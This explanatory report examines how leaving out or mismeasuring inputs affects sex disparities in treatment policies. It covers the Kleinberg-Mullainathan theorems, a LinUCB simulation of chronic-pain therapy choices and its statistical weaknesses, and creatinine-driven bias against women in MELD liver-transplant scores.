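The choice of treatment depends on how much better one treatment is than another. If the records come from a randomised trial and the reward under each treatment is linear in the true features, the analyst can estimate this benefit by fitting a linear model for each treatment and subtracting one prediction from the other. The same formula gives the error in the estimated benefit, with β now standing for the difference between the two treatments' weights.

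An input that predicts how ill patients will be, but not which treatment suits them, cancels out in this subtraction. Leaving it out can therefore widen a gap in prediction error between women and men without changing anyone's treatment.

Even a gap in the estimated benefit does not show which group will be harmed, because that also depends on how harmful the side effects are. Suppose that z in the example is the benefit of a treatment and that two patients, one from each group, both have a recorded value of 2.5. The fitted line predicts a benefit of 2.36 for both, but the true average at that reading is 1.5 in the first group and 3.25 in the second. If the harm from side effects is 2, the policy treats both patients, and the one from the first group is worse off by 0.5 on average. If the harm is 3, the prediction errors are the same but the policy treats neither patient, and the one from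 the second group misses a net benefit of 0.25 on average.

When places are limited, shrinkage may not affect who is treated. With only one input, shrinkage flattens the line but leaves patients in the same order, so a clinic that treats the hundred highest scorers will choose the same hundred. Noise in the input still puts some patients in the wrong order.

Majority weighting also affects models of treatment benefit. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) simulated a randomised experiment on 150 people from one group and 100 from another. They fitted several widely used models of individual benefit, each with group membership as an input. The average predicted benefit was still wrong within the groups, and the size and direction of the error varied between models. The researchers attribute this to the models minimising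 error over the whole population, which does not ensure that errors cancel within each group. The simulation was small, but treatment was randomised, so the errors cannot come from doctors choosing whom to treat.

### Two theorems about simple scores

Designers often leave out inputs to keep a rule short enough for people to understand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that under certain conditions the simpler rule both performs worse and is less fair.

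Their model describes selection, such as a college ranking its applicants and admitting them from the top. Each applicant has a true worth, which depends on their features. A simple score uses some features and ignores others to group applicants into cells, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell is then given the cell's average worth. Efficiency is the average worth of those admitted, and equity is the share of those admitted who come from the disadvantaged group.

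The theorems need four conditions:

1. Once all the features are known, an applicant's group makes no difference to their worth.
2. The advantaged group is more heavily represented at every higher level of worth. Formally, if feature list x has a higher worth than x′, then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D), where μ is the share of the population with those features in the advantaged group A or the disadvantaged group D.
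3. Different sets of applicants do not have the same average worth by coincidence.
4. Each cell's score is its true average.

The first theorem is that any simple score can be replaced by a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable however many people are admitted, and strictly better on both for some number of admissions. The second is that if a score ignores group membership and puts applicants of different worth in the same cell, splitting its cells by group always makes it more efficient and less equitable.

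Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged applicants who write well lose their chance to show it. If fewer disadvantaged applicants write good essays, the college also gains a reason to consider an applicant's background, because it now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew where the rules took effect, and one interpretation is that employers began to use race as a substitute for the missing record.

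The incentive can be strong enough that a decision-maker uses group membership instead of a real qualification. Suppose a college has places for half its applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. An applicant is suitable if they have at least two of three qualifications. In the advantaged group, 90% of applicants have each qualification, compared with 10% in the disadvantaged group, and within each group the qualifications are independent. If the college can check only one fact about each applicant, 91% of those it admits will be suitable if it checks a qualification, and 97% if it checks their group.

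### Do the theorems hold for treatment policies?

The symptom example fits the model if "worth" means the benefit of treatment. Of 1,000 patients, 525 men and 25 women have the symptom (21 to 1), while 350 men and 100 women do not (3.5 to 1). In the theorem's terms, women are the disadvantaged group.

A score that uses no inputs gives all 1,000 patients 0.65. If the clinic can treat only 25 of them, it must choose at random, and about three will be women. A better score ranks the 25 women with the symptom first. All the treated patients are then women, and their average reward is 2 instead of 0.65, so efficiency and equity both improve, as they must under the first theorem.

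A clinic is more likely to restore the symptom as an input without giving women priority. With 550 places, it would then treat exactly the patients who have the symptom. Women's share of the places would fall from 12.5% to 4.5%, so equity in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense would get worse. But women's average reward would rise from −0.22 under random selection to 0.4. The two results differ because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's measure counts a woman's place even if the treatment harms her.

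The second theorem has the same limitation. Splitting the blind score by sex gives men 0.8 and women −0.4, so men go first and, with 500 places, no women are treated. Efficiency rises and equity falls to zero, yet women are better off, because their average rises from −0.2 to 0. The result is different if the treatment helps everybody, for example by giving +2 to patients with the symptom and +1 to those without. Women would then average 0.6 if the 500 places were filled at random, and 0 if men went first. The theorem therefore matters for scarce treatments that nearly everyone could benefit from, such as a therapist's time, and much less for treatments that a clinic can give to anyone but should give only to some.

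The conditions are also harder to meet in medicine. The second requires women to be less likely to benefit at every level, but a group in worse health often has more to gain from treatment. In the invented pain clinic, women missed their step goal more often, so more of them benefited from the long session. Men would therefore be the "disadvantaged" group, and training would reward a policy without the step-goal question for using sex in women's favour.

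A lower average benefit is not enough to satisfy the condition either. In an example by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the disadvantaged group has a lower average worth overall (0.174 against 0.182) but a higher average at each value of the one feature the score uses. Adding group membership to that score improves both efficiency and equity.

The first condition fails whenever a treatment works differently in women and men who have the same recorded features. Suppose a treatment has a benefit of +1 for men who carry a certain marker and −3 for everyone else, and half of each sex carry it. Women are again 12.5% of the patients. A policy that uses the marker but not the patient's sex treats all carriers, because their average benefit is 0.5. Men then average 0.5 and women −1.5. Without the marker, the policy treats nobody and both groups get 0. Removing the marker prevents the harm to women, but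 a policy that used both the marker and sex would do better, with 0.5 for men and 0 for women.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) prove a theorem in *Algorithm Design* that covers such cases. They study decisions instead of rankings and measure the average loss in each group, which is closer to what a treatment policy does. In their model, a regulator decides which inputs are allowed, and someone else then builds the most accurate algorithm. If the algorithm may use group membership, banning any other input that matters to its decisions leaves the regulator worse off, whether the regulator cares about accuracy, the group that does worse or the difference between groups. If it may not, a ban can be the right choice for some regulators. The case for keeping an input therefore depends partly on whether the policy may use sex, for which there is separate evidence.

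Many policies in use don't meet the fourth condition, that every score is a true average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear scores, which add up weighted inputs. Real policies also must rely on averages estimated from a limited number of records.

### When an extra input does harm

An extra input divides the patients into smaller groups, and each group needs its own estimate of the benefit of treatment. With few records, the errors in those estimates can outweigh the value of the extra information. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews the statistical theory of such choices, in which study designs are mostly judged by their expected regret, the average loss over all the samples the study might have drawn.

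Suppose a trial enrolls 140 men and 20 women and gives half of each sex the treatment. The treatment raises every patient's reward by 0.2, but rewards also vary between patients for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. The clinic adopts the treatment if treated patients did better on average than untreated patients.

If the policy makes one decision for all patients, it has about a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the treatment, and the expected loss is 0.02 for both women and men. If it uses sex as an input, the decision for women depends on a comparison of ten patients with ten others. The chance of a mistake is then 33% for women and 12% for men, and the expected loss is 0.065 for women and 0.024 for men. Although the benefit of the treatment does not depend on sex, using sex as an input triples women's expected loss and creates a shortfall gap of 0.04.

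Suppose instead that the treatment lowers women's reward by 0.2. A single decision for everyone would then give women the treatment 83% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.17, while separate decisions would still give them an expected loss of only 0.065. With a difference this large between the sexes, separate decisions are worthwhile even with only 20 women. But a trial with so few women can't reliably show which of the two situations the clinic is in, so the choice has to rest partly on what doctors already know about the treatment.

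A compromise is to move the estimate for women part of the way towards the estimate for everybody, and further when the data include fewer women. Many learning methods do something similar automatically by penalizing complicated models. Persson and colleagues point out that such a penalty can remove the group indicator from the model. Women would then get the recommendation that suits the average patient, even though sex was one of the inputs.

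## The chronic-pain experiment: one algorithm, six sets of inputs

In the invented clinics, a missing input could harm women more than men. Gajane and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated patients modelled on data from real pain patients. They ran one learning algorithm with six sets of inputs and compared the average rewards of women and men. This is the most direct test so far of whether the choice of inputs can make a treatment policy unequal, but the simulated women were modelled on only about 21 real ones.

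### The trial behind the data

The data come from the pain-therapy trial that Piette and colleagues planned in 2016. They recruited 278 US veterans with chronic back pain, 248 of them men, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, the comparison group could have ten 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. For the other patients, the program chose one of the three kinds of session each week. Piette and colleagues assigned patients to the program and the comparison group in a ratio of 1.4 to 1, to give the program more data to learn from.

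The main outcome was disability from back pain, scored from 0 to 24 on a questionnaire. After three months, patients in the program scored 0.72 points better on average than the comparison group (95% confidence interval from 0.62 worse to 2.06 better). After six months they scored 1.24 points better (0 to 2.48). The trial was designed to show that the program was not appreciably worse than standard therapy, and it did so at both times.

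At six months, 37% of the program's patients and 19% of the comparison group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability. For pain intensity, the figures were 29% and 17%. The program used less than half as much therapist time. The University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* reports that 82% of the program's patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those offered standard therapy.

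These results are averages over a group that was almost 90% men. The abstract doesn't report results for women separately, and a trial with about thirty women across two groups could have estimated their benefit only very roughly.

### The reward

The reward in the pain data is the sum of two scores, each between 0 and 0.5, minus a penalty for therapist time. The first score is based on the change in steps walked. The second averages two patient ratings of how much pain interfered with their enjoyment of life and with their general activity. Higher ratings mean more interference, so the reward presumably reverses the scale. The penalty is 0.02 for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one.

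Suppose a patient would score 0.20 for steps and 0.25 for interference whatever the treatment. The reward is then 0.45 after a recorded call, 0.43 after a short session and 0.39 after a long one, so the program should choose the call. A long session is a better choice than the call only if it raises the sum of the two scores by more than 0.06. If only the interference answers improved, they would have to improve by more than 1.2 points on their 0-to-10 scale.

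In their 2016 plan, Piette and colleagues intended to base the reward on step counts alone, and the interference answers became part of it later. This change matters for the experiment because women did worse when the policy lacked one of the inputs most closely related to the reward.

### How LinUCB chooses a treatment

Gajane and colleagues used a contextual bandit called LinUCB. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. LinUCB assumes that the average reward under each treatment is a weighted sum of the patient's inputs, and it learns a separate list of weights for each treatment.

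For every treatment a, LinUCB stores a table of numbers, Mₐ, and a list of numbers, bₐ. Mₐ records what kinds of patients have had the treatment, and bₐ records how their rewards varied with their inputs. At the start, Mₐ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and bₐ contains only zeros. For each decision, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It reads the patient's inputs, x.
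2. It estimates the weights for each treatment: θₐ = Mₐ⁻¹bₐ.
3. It gives each treatment a score: θₐᵀx + α√(xᵀMₐ⁻¹x).
4. It chooses the treatment with the highest score and observes the reward, y.
5. It adds xxᵀ to Mₐ and yx to bₐ, but only for the treatment it chose.

The first part of the score is the predicted reward. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger when few similar patients have had that treatment. The number α scales the bonus.

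The simplest case has one input that always equals 1, so all patients look alike to the algorithm. Let α be 0.3. Suppose 99 patients have had the recorded call, with rewards totaling 45, and 8 have had the long session, with rewards totaling 3.6.

| | M | b | Predicted reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded call | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Long session | 9 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

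LinUCB chooses the long session, although its predicted reward is lower, because it has less evidence about it. If this patient's reward is only 0.20, M for the long session becomes 10 and b becomes 3.8. The prediction falls to 0.38, the bonus to 0.095 and the score to 0.475, so the next patient gets the recorded call. (The eight rewards actually average 0.45, but starting M at 1 instead of 0 pulls the prediction towards zero while there are few data.)

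Li and colleagues derived a value of α that makes the score an upper limit on the true average reward with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.4, but they noted that this may be too cautious in practice and that a smaller value may yield more reward. Gajane and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and used 0.3, which gave the highest average reward. The choice of α had no discernible effect on the gap between women and men.

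Sex was not an input. LinUCB learned one list of weights per treatment from all patients, and seven out of eight were men.

### How the simulator worked

The trial recorded rewards only for the treatments patients received, so Gajane and colleagues built a simulator. For each treatment, they used the records to derive weights that convert a patient's inputs into an expected reward. They simulated a reward by computing this expected reward and adding random noise with the same standard deviation as the treatment's recorded rewards.

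Gajane and colleagues also had to simulate patients, because *Dataset #2 for Piette et al, Data in Brief* (Piette, 2022) covers at most ten weeks for each person in the program. The real patients fell into three clusters, according to how well they were functioning when they joined. For each cluster and each of the ten sessions, the researchers calculated the average inputs of women and of men. A simulated patient's inputs were these averages plus random noise. Each run contained 50,000 interactions, and the researchers repeated every run 100 times.

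The program had treated 168 patients in the trial, about 21 of them (12.5%) women. Gajane and colleagues kept that proportion, so each run had about 6,250 interactions with women, and 100 runs had about 625,000. All of these interactions derive from at most 210 real weeks of treatment. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Gajane and colleagues also gave the percentage of women in each cluster. Those percentages imply eight women in each of two clusters and five in the largest.

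The averages for women in the largest cluster therefore depend on five people. If one of them had rated her pain interference at 9 instead of 4, the cluster's average for women in that session would have been one point higher in every run.

The description includes one list of weights per treatment and no separate lists for women and men. If both sexes share the same weights, a simulated woman and a simulated man with the same inputs respond to treatment in the same way, and the sexes differ only in the inputs they tend to have. In that case, the experiment can't detect a gap that arises because therapy works differently in women than in men.

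A simulated patient's treatment also has no effect on their condition the following week. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the inputs, as LinUCB assumes, but this may not be true for real patients. The program that treated the veterans used information that the simulated policies did not, including a running summary of how each patient had done after each type of session. The results are therefore about LinUCB in a simulator, and the veterans' program may have treated women and men either more equally or less equally than the simulated policies did.

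### The results

The largest set had eight inputs: how often the patient met the step goal, the change in pain intensity, practice of the skills taught in therapy, sleep quality, sleep duration, the two interference answers, and the session number. Each of the other sets left out one or two of these. A "wrong choice" in the table is any treatment other than the one with the highest expected reward for that patient.

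| Set | Inputs left out | Men's reward | Women's reward | Value gap | Men's wrong choices | Women's wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| 2 | Both interference answers | 0.434 | 0.416 | −0.018 | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| 3 | Interference with enjoyment of life | 0.439 | 0.427 | −0.012 | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| 4 | Interference with general activity | 0.442 | 0.430 | −0.012 | 13.7% | 14.5% |
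| 5 | Sleep quality and duration | 0.455 | 0.458 | +0.003 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 6 | Step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 | −0.013 | 14.7% | 15.5% |

With all eight inputs, women had a higher average reward than men. Without the two interference answers, the average reward was 0.012 lower for men and 0.041 lower for women. The value gap went from +0.011 to −0.018, an input effect of −0.029.

Dropping just one of the answers also hurt women far more than men (a loss of about 0.03 for women and 0.004 to 0.007 for men), as did dropping the step goal. Dropping both answers was only somewhat worse for women than dropping either one.

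Gajane and colleagues define fairness as little or no difference between the two groups' average rewards. By that standard, set 1, with a gap of 0.011, is almost as unfair as sets 3 and 4, with gaps of 0.012. But both women and men had higher rewards under set 1, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would miss most of what it gains by asking all the questions.

### Which inputs mattered

Three of the inputs, the step goal and the two interference answers, measure the same things as the reward. In the table, women did worse than men in the four sets that lacked at least one of these inputs, and at least as well as men in the two sets that had all three. Gajane and colleagues don't describe the pattern in these terms.

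The first version of the paper used nine input sets, including all six in the table. One of the extra sets left out the change in pain intensity but kept the three inputs related to the reward. Gajane and colleagues reported that the algorithm did better for men when the step goal or an interference answer was missing, and similarly for women and men otherwise. The result for this extra set fits the pattern and suggests that the disparity depends on whether a missing input is related to the reward, rather than on whether it measures pain. This result is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same patients.

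Set 5 gave both women and men their highest average reward and had the smallest gap, so there was no trade-off between benefit and equality among these six sets. Set 5 may have done better than set 1 because the sleep inputs added more noise than information, but that effect should be small after 50,000 interactions. The improvement is also uncertain. Men's average was 0.009 higher than in set 1, which is less than two standard errors even when counting only the variation between runs.

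Gajane and colleagues leave open whether the bias behind the gaps was already in the data or came from the algorithm. The theory of missing inputs suggests one possible cause. If women's interference answers differ from men's on average, a model without those answers would fit men, the majority, better than women. Piette's dataset is public, so researchers could start by comparing women's and men's average answers.

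### Losses too large for the mistakes

The rewards in the table fall further than the algorithm's mistakes can easily explain. If the simulated patients and their responses to treatment stay the same, a group's average reward can fall only because the policy chooses worse treatments for it. Without the interference answers (set 2), the policy made the wrong choice for 16.6% of women, up from 12.0% under set 1, and women's average reward fell by 0.041. Even if the mistakes under set 1 didn't lower the reward, those under set 2 would have to lower it by an average of about 0.25 each, which is a quarter of the reward scale and four times the deduction for a long session.

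Charts in the first version of the paper suggest that such large mistakes are unlikely. For all nine input sets, regret per decision was no more than about 0.008 for women and for men. With a fixed simulator, dropping an input could then lower a group's average reward by at most that much, a fifth of the loss that the final version reports for women.

Something other than the choice of treatment therefore probably changed between the input sets. Gajane and colleagues may have recalculated the simulator's weights for each set, using only that set's inputs. Their description doesn't rule this out. The simulated patients would then have responded differently to the same treatment depending on which inputs the policy had, and the comparison would mix the effect of the inputs with a change in the patients. Or the final simulator possibly differed from the earlier one in a way that worsened the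 consequences of mistakes.

The rates of wrong choices are a safer guide, because a change that raises or lowers the reward for every treatment equally does not affect which treatment is best. Dropping both interference answers raised the rate of wrong choices by 4.6 percentage points for women and 3.3 for men. The pattern is the same, but the difference is proportionally much smaller than 0.041 against 0.012, and the rate counts trivial and serious mistakes alike.

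### What the p-values measure

Gajane and colleagues report that the difference between women's and men's average reward was statistically significant for every set except set 5.

| Set | Hypothesis tested | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women do better | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| 2 | Women do worse | 0.017 | 0.303 |
| 3 | Women do worse | 0.021 | 0.288 |
| 4 | Women do worse | 0.047 | 0.237 |
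| 5 | Women and men differ | 0.362 | not given |
| 6 | Women do worse | 0.025 | 0.278 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Here the sample is the 100 runs of the simulation, not the patients as in most medical studies, so a small p-value is evidence about further runs rather than about other patients of the same kind. The published p-values match what an ordinary t-test gives for 100 averages for women and 100 for men.

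Running the simulation more times would make these p-values smaller without adding any patients. If the averages and their spread stayed the same, 400 runs would reduce the p-value for set 1 from 0.012 to about 0.000003, and 25 runs would raise it to 0.13. With 1,000 runs, even the difference in set 5 would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.004. The p-values show how precisely Gajane and colleagues measured what happens in their simulator, but the simulator might have been quite different if the trial had recruited 21 other women.

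Resampling the 168 patients, rebuilding the simulator from each sample and repeating the experiment would give a fairer measure of uncertainty. The results would probably vary a lot, because the largest cluster has only five women. How many women a study needs is a separate calculation.

The individual p-values are weaker evidence than they look, even about the simulator. Five of the six tests were one-sided, meaning that they checked for a difference in only one direction, and each time that direction matched the difference in the averages. If Gajane and colleagues chose the directions after seeing the results, those five p-values should be doubled, and set 4 would no longer be significant.

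Six tests also give six chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083. The smallest p-value, 0.012, is above this threshold.

Gajane and colleagues say they also tried other combinations of at least three inputs. They call these six "particularly insightful" and say the rest are available on request. Eight inputs allow 219 such combinations, but the researchers don't say how many they tried, so readers can't work out the right correction for multiple tests. If the researchers picked the six partly because the gaps were interesting, the pattern in the table may be clearer than it would be across all the sets.

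However, none of these tests checks whether the gap *changes* when the inputs do, which is the main question. The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough answer. The gap changed by 0.029 between set 1 and set 2, with a standard error of about 0.009 if all the averages are independent, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002. The changes from set 1 to sets 3, 4 and 6 are between 2.7 and 3.1 standard errors. These three changes and the change to set 2 would all remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. The change from set 1 to set 5 would not, so set 5 may not really be more equal than set 1.

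The main result is therefore hard to dismiss as random variation between runs. In this simulator, the inputs affected how women fared compared with men. More runs could not show whether the same would be true for other veterans.

### How big is the difference for a patient?

Cohen's d measures the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which in a clinical study usually describes how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so the values in the table look like small but real clinical effects.

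However, the standard deviation here appears to measure variation between runs. For set 1, the difference between women and men is 0.011, and the standard deviations of the 100 averages are 0.029 for women and 0.037 for men. Dividing 0.011 by their combined value of 0.033 gives 0.33, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Cohen's d therefore measures how far apart the two sets of averages are and has little to do with how much an individual patient would notice.

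The average reward for men also varies more between runs than chance differences between patients would explain. Each run averages the rewards of about 43,750 interactions with men. Even if individual rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5, these differences would give the average a standard deviation of only about 0.002 across runs. The reported standard deviations for men are between 0.031 and 0.057, so something else that the paper doesn't identify must have varied between runs.

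The reward scale gives a better idea of the clinical size of these differences. If the whole gap of 0.018 in set 2 came from the interference answers, it would be about a third of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, and women's loss of 0.041 would be about 0.8 of a point. The trial counted a 30% improvement in pain intensity as clinically meaningful, which is 1.5 points for someone who starts at 5. The 0.018 gap is also slightly smaller than the 0.02 that the reward deducts for a quarter of an hour with a therapist. Gajane and colleagues say that the clinical significance of the differences is unclear.

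### Other patients and later work

The women in the trial may be unlike most women with chronic pain. Gajane and colleagues point out that women treated by the veterans' health system differ substantially from other women, and that their pain severity, engagement with treatment and response to it may not generalise. Veterans in the system also have high rates of psychiatric illness and substance use disorders.

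The experiment removed each input for everyone at once, so it didn't test inputs that are missing more often for one sex. Gajane and colleagues suggest that such a difference could have a profound effect if, for example, women reported their symptoms less reliably than men. They also note that the penalty for therapist time could, in an extreme case, entirely determine the algorithm's choices. They didn't vary this penalty, so the gaps might be different in a clinic with more therapists.

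The second half of their paper proposes an algorithm that learns which input set to use. It relies on the same simulator, so its success is not a separate test of whether the gaps are real.

No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. In the May 2024 talk *RL-Driven Pain Care Recommendations*, Gajane (2024) said that the results showed disparities by race as well as gender, but the paper covers only gender. The closest follow-up comes from the University of Michigan, where Piette works. Its digital health and AI programme, e-HAIL, announced a talk on checking such policies for bias between patient groups, using clinical data from a study of chronic pain and the risk of opioid misuse. That work concerns which groups the policy gives treatment to. It could find that women get less of a therapist's time than men without showing whether they benefit less, or whether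 different inputs would change the result.

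## An input that reads differently in women and men: creatinine in liver transplant scores

Since 2002, transplant doctors have relied on an input that is less reliable for women than for men, a problem the pain experiment did not test. In the United States and many other countries, a patient's place in the queue for a donated liver depends mainly on a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). One of its inputs is creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests failing kidneys. Women have less muscle than men on average, so a woman tends to have lower creatinine, and therefore a lower score, than a man whose kidneys work equally well.

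### The formula

Kamath, Wiesner and colleagues (2001), in *A Model to Predict Survival in Patients With End-Stage Liver Disease*, proposed using MELD to rank patients by their risk of dying within three months. The model came from data on patients who had a procedure to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver, and Kamath and colleagues tested it on 2,278 others. They used the c-statistic, which is roughly how often the higher-scoring of two patients dies first, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning a perfect ranking. MELD's c-statistic ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 across four groups of patients.

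Their formula was

MELD = 3.8 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.6 ln(creatinine) + 6.4 × cause,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. "Cause" is 0 for liver disease due to alcohol or blocked bile flow and 1 for everything else. Kamath and Kim (2007), in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD)*, describe the version that US transplant authorities adopted in February 2002. It adds 6.43 for everybody, whatever the cause, and uses a more exact creatinine weight of 9.57. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 mg/dL counts as 4.

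Suppose a man and a woman both have a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and equally damaged kidneys, but his creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL and hers is 1.2. His score is higher by 9.57 × ln(1.5/1.2), or about 2.1 points, and after rounding he has 19 and she has 17. Her bilirubin would have to rise from 3 to 5.3 to match his score.

The loss varies among women. If her creatinine were 0.8 and his 1.0, both would count as 1 and she would lose nothing. Women on dialysis also lose nothing, because all dialysis patients get the maximum of 4. In between, the loss can reach 4.9 points, according to a US analysis cited in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024).

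The direction of this error depends on the patient's sex, unlike noise that affects everyone equally. A model fitted to women and men together, without sex as an input, has to treat a creatinine of 1.2 the same way in both. It will tend to underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's, and training on more records won't correct this.

### Two points in a queue

In *Model for end-stage liver disease (MELD) and allocation of donor livers* (2003), 1.9% of patients with MELD scores below 9 died within three months while waiting, compared with 71.3% of those with scores of 40 or more. Livers go first to the patients with the highest scores. If the livers in one area usually run out at a score of 28, a man with 29 gets an offer, while an equally ill woman with 27 has to wait until she gets worse or the queue gets shorter. Many transplant centres also require a minimum score for listing, so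 a low score can keep a woman out of the queue.

Women in the United States were already less likely than men to get a liver transplant before MELD was introduced. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites a difference of 9% before and 14% after.

*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* (Wiering, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) covers 20,018 adults who were on Germany's waiting list between 2003 and 2017. Women received transplants at 0.89 times the rate of men before Germany adopted MELD in December 2006, and at 0.77 times the rate afterward (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.81). Yet two years after joining the list, similar shares of women and men had died or become too ill for surgery (23.9% and 24.3%). At any given time, a waiting woman was slightly less likely to die than a waiting man. This suggests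 that the women on the list were not sicker than the men overall, though they could still have been sicker than men with the same score.

Spain has more organ donors per head than any other country, and waits there are short. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues followed 4,697 men and 1,374 women there; 85.9% of the men and 83.7% of the women received a liver. Within 90 days, 4.5% of men and 5.4% of women had died or become too ill for a transplant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for age, height, laboratory results and other factors, women's risk was 57% higher (confidence interval 9% to 128%). Women and men had almost the same average MELD score, although the women's kidneys were working less well.

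### How much of the difference is due to creatinine?

Many donated livers are too large for a small patient, so surgeons turn down offers for short women that they would accept for most men. Patients with liver cancer also get extra points, because their laboratory results don't reflect the risk that the tumour will grow. More men than women get these points, because liver cancer is more common in men. Both problems would remain even if creatinine measured kidney function equally well in everyone.

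Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) reports US results presented by Heimbach, who helped develop the newer score. Women were 8.4% less likely than men to receive a liver after adjusting for body size, and 4.7% less likely after adjusting for creatinine. Heimbach called creatinine the primary factor. Another US analysis, cited by Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues, found that even women taller than 170 cm were 10% less likely to have a transplant than men of the same height.

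Wiering and colleagues emphasize height more. Adjusting for it raised the estimate of women's transplant rate relative to men's in Germany from 0.77 to 0.85, while adjusting for liver cancer raised it only to 0.82. But shorter people also tend to have less muscle, so adjusting for height may remove part of the creatinine effect as well as the effect of donor livers not fitting.

The German data show the creatinine effect more directly. Among patients who received a liver and were not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function (52 against 69 mL per minute). Wiering and colleagues calculated that men with the same kidney function as these women would have had a creatinine of 1.19 mg/dL. The ratio of 0.94 to 1.19 is about the same as in the example of 1.2 and 1.5. Creatinine lowers women's scores, but how much it contributes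 to the difference in transplants between women and men seems to vary between countries, and nobody has measured it cleanly.

### Adding points or measuring the kidneys better

*MELD 3.0* (Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues, 2021) revised MELD-Na, a version of the score with blood sodium that the United States had used since 2016. The new score keeps creatinine and adds sex as an input, giving every woman 1.33 extra points. It also adds albumin (a protein made by the liver), changes the other weights, and counts creatinine above 3 as 3.

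*Comparison of Postoperative MELD-Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* prints the full formula. For a patient with a sodium of 137 mmol/L and an albumin of 3.5 g/dL, several terms are zero and it reduces to

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 6.

With these values, the man in the example again scores 19 and the woman now scores 18. The extra 1.33 points make up only about half of her loss, partly because creatinine has a larger weight than before. A woman with a creatinine of 0.8 gets the same extra points, although she had lost none.

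According to The Hospitalist (2021), Kim and colleagues developed MELD 3.0 on 20,587 US candidates and tested it on another 8,823. The c-statistic rose from 0.862 to 0.869. When they simulated liver allocation under each score, deaths on the waiting list fell from 7,850 to 7,788. These improvements are small, and the main argument for MELD 3.0 is about which candidates it moves up the list.

The Gender-Equity Model for Liver Allocation (GEMA), which Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues published in 2023, changes the measurement instead. It replaces creatinine with the Royal Free estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, a formula designed for people with liver disease. That estimate still uses creatinine and sex, but only to calculate kidney function, so the size of the correction depends on how well a woman's kidneys work. The researchers fitted GEMA to British patients and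 tested it in Australia, where the version with sodium, GEMA-Na, predicted deaths better than MELD-Na or MELD 3.0.

The Spanish study compared all four scores. The first column of figures shows how much higher the 90-day risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant was for women than for men with the same score, after further adjustment. The c-statistics are for the 3,606 patients without tumours.

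| Score | Women's remaining excess risk (95% interval) | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 54% (7% to 122%) | 0.703 |
| MELD-Na | 48% (3% to 113%) | 0.726 |
| MELD 3.0 | 27% (−12% to 82%) | 0.726 |
| GEMA-Na | 31% (−9% to 87%) | 0.753 |

An excess risk of about 30% remains for women under both newer scores, but only 74 women died or became too ill for a transplant, too few to show whether this excess is real. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the loss of statistical significance that both scores corrected the disparity.

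The evidence that GEMA-Na ranks patients better overall is more convincing. The researchers worked out who would have received the 1,838 livers transplanted within 90 days in patients without tumours. For 270 of these livers, the recipient would have differed between MELD 3.0 and GEMA-Na. Of the patients who would have received a liver only under GEMA-Na, 6.3% died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 2.2% of those who would have received one only under MELD 3.0. More women would have received livers under MELD 3.0, but they were at lower risk. Among women, the two scores' c-statistics (0.755 and 0.745) were too close to show which score ranked patients better.

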